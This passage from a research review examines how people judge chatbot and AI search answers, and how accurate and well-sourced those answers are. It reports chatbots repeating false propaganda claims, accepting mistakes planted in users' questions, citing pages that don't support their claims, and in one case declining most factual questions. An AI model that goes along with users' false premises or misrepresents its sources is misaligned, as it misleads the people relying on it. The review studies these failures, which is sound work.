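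Before either of these studies, *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of format. Its 606 participants saw texts in a ChatGPT interface, in a Wikipedia interface or as raw text, and found them about equally credible. Anderl and her colleagues attribute this to the conversational element being less noticeable, since participants saw still images and never watched ChatGPT type.

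The Polish results suggest a different explanation, that a chat format may mainly make people less likely to notice or penalise errors. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images but found an effect only on false texts. The texts that Huschens and colleagues used contained no major errors, so the format should have had little or no effect there. The three studies would then agree better than their headline results suggest, though nobody has yet tested this by adding errors to the 2023 materials.

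### Does streaming text hide errors?

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying a few words at a time as the model generates them. Streaming could make errors harder to catch. Readers of a static page can reread and compare sentences at any moment, but people watching a recording of ChatGPT have to follow at the speed of the typing. Users of ChatGPT itself can reread the answer afterwards, but many may have formed an opinion by then.

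The measurements by Anderl and her colleagues give this explanation little direct support. People who watched ChatGPT type reported about as much mental effort as people who read the Wikipedia pages, and they found the text about as easy to understand. Self-reported effort is a crude measure, though, because people can feel fully attentive without rereading a line. The ChatGPT group felt more strongly that they were interacting with an intelligent being, with average ratings on a seven-point scale of 3.72 for ChatGPT and 2.49 for Wikipedia in the first experiment, and 3.53 and 2.56 in the second. People who felt this more strongly also rated the answers as more credible. The researchers warn against reading that as cause and effect, because they measured the feeling after the credibility ratings and didn't vary it separately.

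Streaming an answer may lead people to rate it more highly by letting them see the work. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied blind votes, in which people compare two chatbot answers without knowing which models wrote them. Some of the answers were stored texts that could either stream onto the screen or appear all at once. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete and more often incorrect.

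People tend to value a result more when they can see effort going into it, which psychologists call the "labor illusion," and this would account for the difference. If so, any streamed answer gets extra credit, whether true or false. The missed-errors explanation predicts that false answers benefit most, as they did in the Polish study. A vote for the better of two answers can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't show whether voters overlooked mistakes.

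How long people wait for an answer seems to matter less. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people found responses more thoughtful after a delay of 9 to 20 seconds than after 2 seconds, but their trust was moderate and hardly changed with the delay. A long pause while a product searches the web may therefore make its answer seem more thoughtful without making people believe it more.

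Streaming can't fully explain the effect, because the false health texts gained credibility when shown in still images of a ChatGPT conversation. Something about the layout of a question followed by a direct reply, or about what people associate with that layout, was enough to make the texts more credible.

### What a label does

An AI label can lower trust in an answer even when a conversational format makes it seem more credible. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that people trusted identical text less when it was labelled as AI-generated than when it was presented as ordinary search results. This is compatible with the finding that text seems more credible from a chatbot than from an encyclopedia, because an AI label invites people to apply their general opinion of AI. That opinion was also the less favourable one when Anderl and her colleagues asked about sources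 directly. The typing and conversational layout affect how people receive the answer without prompting them to consider their opinion of AI.

An AI Overview carries this kind of label on a page people associate with search. None of the experiments on chat formats tested that combination.

Labels that claim expertise have had mixed results. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, asked 491 people to consider using an AI model for a health question. Some read that the model was general-purpose and others that it was professional. The "professional" label made people view the model more favourably, see less risk in using it and be more willing to use it. But participants never saw an answer, so they had to judge the model from its description, a media message about AI and a report of other users' experiences.

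A preregistered experiment in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* compared the labels "AI nurse" and "ChatGPT". On average, people did not rate either one as significantly more competent than the other (p = 0.55). The difference between an AI nurse and a human nurse was much larger. The title of a trusted profession apparently did little on its own to make an AI seem more expert than a well-known chatbot.

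### Promises made before use

Companies also shape expectations before anyone reads an answer, through launch announcements, product pages and comparisons with people. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a holiday with a chatbot secretly operated by a human customer-service worker. The operators gave the chatbot the same high level of ability in every group and didn't know what each participant had been told about it.

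In the first study, the researchers told participants that the bot was modelled after a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler". A fifth group got no description. The analysis covered 140 people. Before the conversation, those who had read one of the two competent descriptions expected a more usable bot, at 3.10 on a five-point scale against 2.41 for the others. Afterwards, people who had expected a teenager or a toddler rated the bot as more usable than those who had expected a professional or an executive did, at 4.02 against 3.58. They were also more willing to keep using it, at 4.25 against 3.42.

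Both groups found the bot more usable than they had expected, but low expectations were easier to exceed. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. The opposite is assimilation, in which people's judgement of an experience moves towards what they were told to expect.

A second study, with 120 people, added intermediate comparisons such as a "middle schooler" and a "recent graduate". Only the "toddler" description gave a clear advantage, so a slightly modest description may help a company very little. The third study shows why companies would still avoid the toddler description. Khadpe and colleagues asked 80 people who had not used the bot how interested they were in trying it. Descriptions that promised competence attracted more interest, scoring 2.95 against 1.5 for the others, even if they make users harder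 to please later.

Initial descriptions had a more lasting effect when people used actual language models. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models after showing them a web page about a model from the same family. The page gave the model's name and ability scores. A third of participants read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger one and a third about a weaker one. Someone might read about GPT-5 and then unknowingly use GPT-3.5.

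Participants used a model to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, those who had read about a stronger model than the one they would use (the oversold group) rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, and those who had read about a weaker one (the undersold group) rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its opinion and the undersold group had raised it, but the gap did not fully close, even though the oversold group had worse models overall. Two thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in the family and two thirds of the undersold group had the strongest, because nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest.

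The same imbalance also makes the findings on behaviour harder to interpret. In the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to what people had read, but a weaker model could also lead people to keep asking.

What people had read about the model had no significant effect on the quality of their work, which depended on the model they actually used. The quality of the work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions rose when people felt that the model had met or exceeded their expectations and when they felt more capable of working with it. The tasks may partly explain this, because whether an acronym is funny is a matter of taste, and participants had few facts with which to correct a first impression.

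The travel bot produced contrast, while the language models produced mostly assimilation. The toddler was an extreme comparison that a competent human could easily beat, whereas the claims on the 2026 web pages were believable and concerned products people had heard of. Even with those pages there was some contrast, since people revised their opinions most when the page had been furthest from the truth. Neither experiment measured whether grand claims about a system make people believe its false answers. Usability and perceived intelligence are judgments of a system, and the encyclopedia paradox suggests that judgments of individual answers may not follow them.

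### Machine, tool or companion

One pair of experiments examined whether the way language models are described affects how people respond to their factual answers. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos, each under five minutes. One presented language models as machines with internal mechanics, one as tools for particular tasks and one as potential companions. All three had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data.

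In the first study, 470 people watched one of the videos or none and then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The companion video raised these ratings to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It also made models seem more human-like, but trust in their output was lowest after this video, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77.

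In surveys by Cheng and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues, people who saw AI as more human-like tended to trust it more. If human-likeness by itself produced trust, the companion video should have raised both. Perhaps people want different things from a companion and from a source of facts, so describing a model as good company makes it sound less suited to looking things up. Or perhaps human-likeness raises trust when the user feels addressed in a conversation, and hearing about it in a video doesn't have the same effect.

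The second study, nine months later, tested how much people relied on a language model's answers. After the videos, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with a response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the authorities have banned all diving there.

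The videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. They did so 75 percent of the time after the machine video, 74 percent after the tool video, 77 percent after the companion video and 76 percent after no video. People also couldn't tell when Theta was right. They agreed with 71 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers had chosen questions that most people couldn't answer from their own knowledge, and some participants may have already held the mistaken beliefs found in Theta's wrong answers.

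Agreement fell from 85 percent for consistent responses to 62 percent for inconsistent ones. The drop was larger among people who had watched the machine video, from 87 to 57 percent, and this was the only clear effect of the videos on reliance. Chen, Kim and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine keeps people more alert.

In this experiment, the extra caution gave participants no built-in advantage, because Theta's contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones. With ordinary products, a contradiction is probably a better sign of an error, so the same caution could be useful. It still wouldn't help with wrong answers that are consistent, and participants accepted most of those whichever video they had seen.

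## Does adding search make answers more accurate?

People in the Theta experiment accepted most of the wrong answers they saw, so it matters how many wrong answers real products give. Searching the web cuts that number sharply when the product finds a reliable page that contains the answer. The benefit shrinks, and can disappear, when false reports crowd out accurate ones or when the user's question contains a mistake.

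### The same models with search on and off

Breaking news allows the clearest comparison, because models can't have learned it in training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from BBC reports published the same day in six languages. Each question had five possible answers and was about a detail, such as which city was hosting a round of peace talks.

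With search on, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 and GPT-5 85.0. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0. In a comparison the researchers ran with search off, scores fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent.

Even 51 percent is well above the 20 percent expected from blind guessing. A model can often use background knowledge to pick out the likely answer from five options, but people asking a chatbot a question don't supply options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average and by 11 to 13 points for the best systems. The best of these products were therefore probably right a little over 80 percent of the time on ordinary questions about the day's news.

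Most of the errors came from the search step. When a model found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, attributes 39 percent of errors to searches that found nothing relevant enough. In another 33 percent, the model found a page on the same subject that gave different facts. For example, one model was asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. It found an English-language industry site and answered 10 percent, but the BBC's Hindi report had said 7 percent. Accuracy in Hindi was 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent for the other language services.

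The ranking of the products reflects their access to BBC pages as well as the quality of their models. The test was built on BBC reports, and the BBC tries to keep AI companies from copying its pages, so companies that comply are at a disadvantage. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its responses, and Claude never did.

### Obscure facts, from memory and from the web

Older facts are a fairer test of a model's memory, since they may have been in its training data. OpenAI released a benchmark for this, SimpleQA, in late 2024. Its 4,326 short questions each have a single correct answer, and most are about obscure topics. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had answered incorrectly.

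In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that some of SimpleQA's reference answers were incorrect, a third of its questions asked for a date, and 119 concerned the founding of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions. One asks for the birthday of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, which is the same kind of question as the one about Claude Shannon, but about a much less famous person.

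A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score combines two proportions:

F1 = 2CA / (C + A)

C is the share of all questions the model answered correctly, and A is the share it got right among those it attempted. A wrong answer lowers the score more than "I don't know" does, which is an improvement on the tests Kalai and his colleagues criticised. But a model with a score of 50 percent still gains, on average, from any guess with more than a one-in-four chance of being right.

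Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score in 2025, at 55.6, and GPT-5 scored 52.3. Claude Opus 4 scored only 28.3, mainly because it declined to answer 64.5 percent of the questions. When it did answer, it was right 54 percent of the time, about as often as Gemini. With search and other tools, models answered nearly all the same questions correctly, up from about half, though Haas and colleagues give no exact score. They advise using the benchmark only to test memory.

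In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from memory and with search, using different questions for each test. The memory test has 2,104 questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers kept only questions that five freely downloadable models had all failed to answer from memory. Most of the 1,884 questions in the search test take several steps to answer. An example is to name the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model used the same search engine, Brave, so the results don't measure the search systems in the companies' own products.

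The table shows five of the models, all from 2025. Figures are rounded percentages, and the "wrong" columns are what is left after subtracting correct and declined answers.

| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: declined | Memory: wrong | Search: correct | Search: declined | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 1 | 22 | 84 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 13 | 31 | 78 | 9 | 13 |
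| Grok 4 | 59 | 8 | 34 | 75 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31 | 14 | 55 | 73 | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 | 68 | 16 | 68 | 23 | 10 |

The memory and search scores come from different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure how much search adds. The spread across all 15 models is more informative. Accuracy ranged from 16 to 76 percent when models answered from memory and from 60 to 84 percent when they used search, so search makes up for much of what a weaker model doesn't know.

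Adding search makes answers more accurate, but in different ways for different models. GPT-5 mini mostly declined to answer from memory but could answer with search. Claude 4.5 Opus tried to answer most questions from memory and got them wrong, but its share of wrong answers was far lower with search. The drop in wrong answers matters more to users who can't recognise them, because they at least know to look elsewhere after a refusal.

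Another part of FACTS resembles a retrieval-augmented product, in that the model receives a document and is told to write a fairly long answer using only that document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74 percent. Models in the BBC test rarely made mistakes once they had the right page, but they only had to pick out one detail. Writing several paragraphs that stick to a document is evidently harder.

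### How accurate are Google's AI Overviews?

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test Google's AI Overviews on the SimpleQA questions. Oumi's software entered each question as a Google search, copied the AI Overview and had GPT-5 compare it with the reference answer. The company also checked a small sample of GPT-5's verdicts by hand. It ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the Overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the test covered 4,326 searches, and the Overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October and 91 percent in February.

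Google searched the web in both rounds, so the improvement must have come from the new model or from other changes Google made in those months. Some of the remaining errors came from misreading sources. Asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. It also said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to the Hall's site, which lists him as a member.

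Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and that its questions are unlike what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by about 3 percent, so the choice should matter little.

Google's point about errors in the reference answers is stronger than Oumi's reply suggests, because the scores Oumi cites are for models answering from memory. A few faulty reference answers make little difference to the score of a model that misses nearly half the questions, but they could account for much of the 9 percent marked wrong for a system that scores 91 percent. Haas and colleagues explain that the scores are so similar because removing bad questions made their set easier, and dropping questions that every leading model could answer then made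 it harder again.

When they checked 1,218 of the questions for conflicting sources, they dropped 145, or 12 percent, which gives a rough idea of how common faulty reference answers are. The share in the full set is presumably lower, because they had picked those 1,218 partly for difficulty, and a faulty reference answer makes a question look difficult. Still, some of Google's "errors" were probably correct answers. The Goldsboro and Yo-Yo Ma answers were wrong, since the pages Google had found contradicted them.

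Google is also right that these aren't typical searches, but Overviews could be either more or less accurate on typical ones. Everyday factual searches are mostly easier than SimpleQA, so Overviews probably do better on them. But SimpleQA has no questions about symptoms or disputed subjects, where there may be no short answer to check against. Oumi also counted an Overview as correct if it answered the question, even if it got other details wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes one that correctly gave Dick Drago's age at death but got the date wrong.

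The Times estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year come to about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is about 51 million. The total would be that high only if every search produced an Overview and were as hard as a SimpleQA question. The true number is likely to be large, but it can't be calculated from this test. The Decoder points out that Oumi also didn't compare the Overviews with what people would have learned from the ordinary results. In February, more than half of the correct answers had links that didn't fully support them, which made the answers harder to check.

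### When the web is unreliable

SimpleQA questions have published answers that few people have reason to dispute. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, instead tests chatbots on ten false claims circulating in the news. It puts each claim to every chatbot in three versions. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), one version is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one comes from a user with malicious intentions.

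According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of answers in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over that year, many of them gained web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. NewsGuard concludes that the push to make chatbots more responsive also made them more likely to spread propaganda.

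Chatbots gave more correct answers in 2025 than in 2024, as well as more false ones. In 2024, 18 percent of responses were false and 31 percent were refusals, which leaves 51 percent correct. In 2025, 35 percent were false, none were refusals, and 65 percent were correct. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 percent, so the end of refusals accounts for roughly half of the overall increase in false responses. It may also explain part of the other half, because the questions that chatbots declined in 2024 were probably the riskier ones.

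Web search caused some of the errors. The Decoder reports that chatbots confused long-established newspapers with Russian propaganda sites that had similar names. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network of pro-Russian sites in March 2025, then began using the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

But the results for individual products don't follow a simple pattern. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) and other outlets reported that Perplexity's rate of false answers rose from zero to 47 percent. Adding search can't explain that rise, because Perplexity has always searched the web. Claude's rate stayed at 10 percent. Each product gave only 30 answers, and NewsGuard changes the claims from one edition to the next, so large swings are to be expected. The average was 20 percent in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025),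 only a month before the 35 percent result. In January 2026 it was just over 28 percent for 11 products, including ChatGPT-5.2, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Chatbots with web access did better than ordinary search engines in one test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026 they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports outright failures in 12 of 180 chatbot answers and 18 of 120 pages of search results.

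NPR counted a results page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story, so a page with one accurate link among several false ones would pass. This standard was generous to the search engines, but one of the four was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the failure rate.

The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of the questions where they appeared. DuckDuckGo's were in between. All three appear at the top of a results page, so a user who has learned how far to trust one could be badly wrong about another. Google again called the questions "rare" and said many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links.

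NPR's results look much better than NewsGuard's partly because NPR asked easier questions, none of them from a user with malicious intentions. The six products NPR tested also didn't include Perplexity or Inflection's Pi, which had done worst in August 2025, and the chatbots were a year newer.

The accuracy of answers depends heavily on how much accurate material the web contains on a story. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76 percent of those that none had covered. Search can't retrieve a correction that nobody has written yet, and even a published correction isn't always enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several chatbots both before and after it had written about the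 claims.

### Questions that contain a mistake

In one question, NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot corrected the mistake. Chatbots did much worse when Suzgun and colleagues planted smaller mistakes, such as attributing a statement to the wrong person, in questions about American and Canadian news. Four leading models scored between 88 and 96 percent on the accurate versions of the questions. On the altered versions, Grok 4 scored 70 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 55, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46 and GPT-5 19.

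Noticing a false premise and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false premises but often failed to give the correct answer afterwards. Grok 4 flagged only 59 percent but had the best score because its searches often found the correct facts anyway.

The monastery story was a propaganda campaign that journalists had written about. When a user misremembers who said something, no article exists to correct them. The product has to detect that the pages it found don't match the question, and it is easier to generate an answer that accepts the user's mistake. A person who is slightly confused about a news story is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than one who repeats a famous lie.

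### What journalists find in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reported much worse results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study published with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. For Gemini the figure was 76 percent, largely because of poor sourcing.

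The 45 percent figure is often quoted as an error rate, but it includes problems such as missing or misleading sources. Major accuracy problems affected 20 percent of answers, which is much closer to the result of the BBC-based test by Suzgun and colleagues when the multiple-choice options were removed. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 percent in an earlier study to 37 percent, according to the EBU. These results don't show how search affected accuracy, because the broadcasters didn't test the same products without it.

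Long answers also give journalists more to find fault with. If an answer makes 20 independent statements and each has a 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is 33 percent. This may help explain the results of a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok over 3,100 questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That risk applies to readers who rely on the whole answer and is lower for those who want only one fact from it.

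The worst results come from asking AI tools to find a particular news article, a task that search engines were made for. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of eight AI search tools on this task. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT Search was completely right on 28 percent of 200 queries and completely wrong on 57 percent. Perplexity did best and was still wrong on 37 percent. Many different reports can supply the answer to a question about an event, but only one page is correct when the user wants a particular article. The products are also much older than those in the 2026 tests, so these rates shouldn't be taken as current.

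### Asking once and asking again

A product's average accuracy doesn't show whether it fails on the same questions every time. The Decoder notes that Google can produce different AI Overviews for identical searches made seconds apart. A product that is right 91 percent of the time might always answer the same 91 questions in a hundred correctly and miss the other nine. Or it might have a 91 percent chance of answering each question correctly every time, in which case it would get a given question right five times in a row only 62 percent of the time.

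If two products each answer 91 percent of questions correctly, but one fails on the same questions every time and the other fails at random, somebody who asks a question once has a 9 percent risk of a wrong answer with either. If a developer reports the best of five attempts per question, the first product would still score 91 percent, while the second would score almost 100, although it would be no more accurate for a user who asks once. Suzgun and colleagues counted one response per model for each question, so their main scores describe the experience of asking once.

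Repeating a question can expose a guess, as it did with Adam Kalai's birthday. This works less well with search, because a product that keeps finding the same outdated page will probably keep giving the same wrong answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that he asks chatbots to review the evidence and sources and then summarise them, and that the second response is usually better.

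## Do the cited pages support the answers?

Asking a chatbot to review its sources, as Caulfield does, helps only if those sources support its answer. Researchers measure how often they do by splitting answers into separate claims, opening the cited pages and judging whether any page supports each claim.

For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had human raters check the citations in answers from four AI search products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, a figure that Seo, Jeong and colleagues still quote in *Verified Misguidance* (2026). Grossman and colleagues note that about a quarter of the citations in the study didn't support the sentence they accompanied. All four products have since changed or closed, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

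### How an audit works

Newer audits use language models for most of the work, which lets researchers check tens of thousands of claims. Xu and colleagues had a model turn each AI Overview into a list of single facts. One Overview gave the dates, venues and broadcasters of the 2026 NFL Draft. The model extracted 13 claims from it, including that ABC would broadcast the draft, but left out ESPN, which the Overview had listed first. When two people checked the lists for 100 Overviews, they found only 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but 273 missing facts.

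The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the Overview cited, and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The claim itself | 84.6% |
| Vague | The claim in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information about the claim | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Something that contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
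| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

To check the model's labels, two people labelled 100 of the claims, 20 from each category. Their labels matched the model's in 98 cases. In the other two, the model overrated how well the cited page supported the claim.

Model judges aren't always this reliable, and an easy test can hide their weaknesses. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a judge tuned to catch 90 percent of deliberately mismatched passages caught only 37 percent of the harder cases that people had marked as unsupported. Two judges can also disagree about the same links. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on open questions in biomedicine, one model marked 15.9 percent of citations as pointing to the wrong paper, and another marked 10.6 percent.

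### One unsupported claim in nine

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google's public lists of trending searches. Over 40 days in March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 searches, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews and 98,020 claims that they could check. The cited pages didn't support 11.0 percent of these claims.

In most of these cases, the pages didn't mention the claim. One Overview listed AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, but the cited pages named only other sellers. Contradictions were less than half as common. One Overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A claim missing from the pages may still be true, and the model may have learned it in training, whereas a contradiction means that either the Overview or the page is wrong.

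The 11 percent may overstate the problem. The researchers' software didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, which made up about 14 percent of the links. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would drop to about 5.3 percent. Weather pages also changed after Google generated an Overview but before the researchers saved them, so correct temperatures could count as unsupported. This is the main reason only 48 percent of claims in the climate category had support, compared with 95 percent in health, the best category.

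Citing better websites wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support for the claims were largely independent. A model can add an unsupported detail whether it is summarizing a Reuters report or a blog post.

### From claims to whole answers

Oumi's results look much worse. According to press reports of its test, 37 percent of the correct AI Overviews were ungrounded in October 2025 and 56 percent in February 2026. Oumi itself reports that 39 percent of all February Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Since 91 percent were correct, about 57 percent of the correct ones must have been ungrounded, which is close to the press figure.

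Much of the distance between 11 percent and 56 percent comes from counting different things. Xu and his colleagues counted claims, while Oumi counted answers, and a single unsupported claim makes a whole answer ungrounded. If each claim in an answer has a probability p of lacking support, independently of the others, the probability that an answer with n claims has at least one unsupported claim is

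P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.11 and n = 7, this gives 1 − 0.89⁷, or about 0.56. A product with support for 89 percent of its claims would therefore produce more ungrounded answers than grounded ones, even with only seven claims per answer.

The Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims on average. If claims failed independently, as the formula assumes, 78 percent of Overviews that long would have at least one unsupported claim. The actual figure was 58 percent, partly because some Overviews were short and partly because failures tend to cluster. In 205 Overviews, more than half of the claims lacked support, while 3,141 had no unsupported claims.

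The two audits' figures for whole answers are close, at 58 and 56 percent. This is partly a coincidence, because their figures for single claims differ widely. Oumi found support for only 67 percent of claims, so its rate of unsupported claims is three times the other audit's.

The audits used different questions and criteria. Oumi asked about the obscure facts in SimpleQA, while trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment. Xu and his colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any cited page. Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links highlighted, and it acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* warns that cutting a source down to its opening lines can multiply the apparent rate of unsupported claims. The effect on Oumi's figures is probably smaller, because a passage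 chosen by Google should be more relevant than a page's opening lines, but it would still raise Google's apparent rate of unsupported claims.

These differences can't explain why ungrounded answers became more common between October and February, since Oumi used the same method and compared the same questions. Oumi suggests that newer models may hallucinate more. Longer answers would also cause an increase.

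### Health answers

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SourceCheckup, which automatically checks the sources that models give for medical statements. According to the summary of the results in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50 and 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported.

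Google's health answers did no better in a more recent audit. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI, into Google. They used HallOumi, a public model made by Oumi, to compare the answers with the cited pages. It classified 47.1 percent of the statements it could check as supported. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

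HallOumi was stricter than people. Their judgments differed on 19 of the 100 statements that both checked, and in 16 of those cases people found support where HallOumi didn't. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 56.7 percent of statements had support, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 69 percent. Another fifth of all statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no citation.

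The 57 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 95 percent that Xu and colleagues found for health. They had only 74 health Overviews, all from trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient. But in the 2026 health audit, support was only slightly lower for harder questions, falling from 52 percent for the simplest to 46 percent for the most complex. The difference in criteria probably explains more of the gap. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to each statement.

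In the health audit, Overviews also had no links at all for 17.6 percent of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4 percent of low-risk ones. The pattern was weaker for short questions, which are closer to what people usually type into Google.

### Links in the wrong place

Chatbots often find a source for a claim but don't cite it directly after the claim. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and on the researchers' own tests of the companies' models. Only 30 to 46 percent of claims were supported by the citation directly after them. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims matched pages that the chatbot had retrieved but never cited.

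A reader who checks only the nearest link would count all of these claims as unsupported, but the researchers had the full search records and could find a source for most of them. Roughly 15 to 20 percent of claims, or more, matched nothing the chatbot had found. The table shows how much the share of claims counted as supported depends on where the researchers looked.

| Audit | Questions | Where researchers looked for support | Claims with support |
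|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of every page cited in the Overview | 89% |
| Oumi | Obscure facts | Passages highlighted by Google's links | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health | Pages attached to the statement | 57% after correction |
| Amani and colleagues | Users' own chatbot questions | Citation directly after the claim | 30–46% |

The first three rows are about AI Overviews and the last is about chatbots, so the table can't rank the products.

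### Sources that don't suit the question

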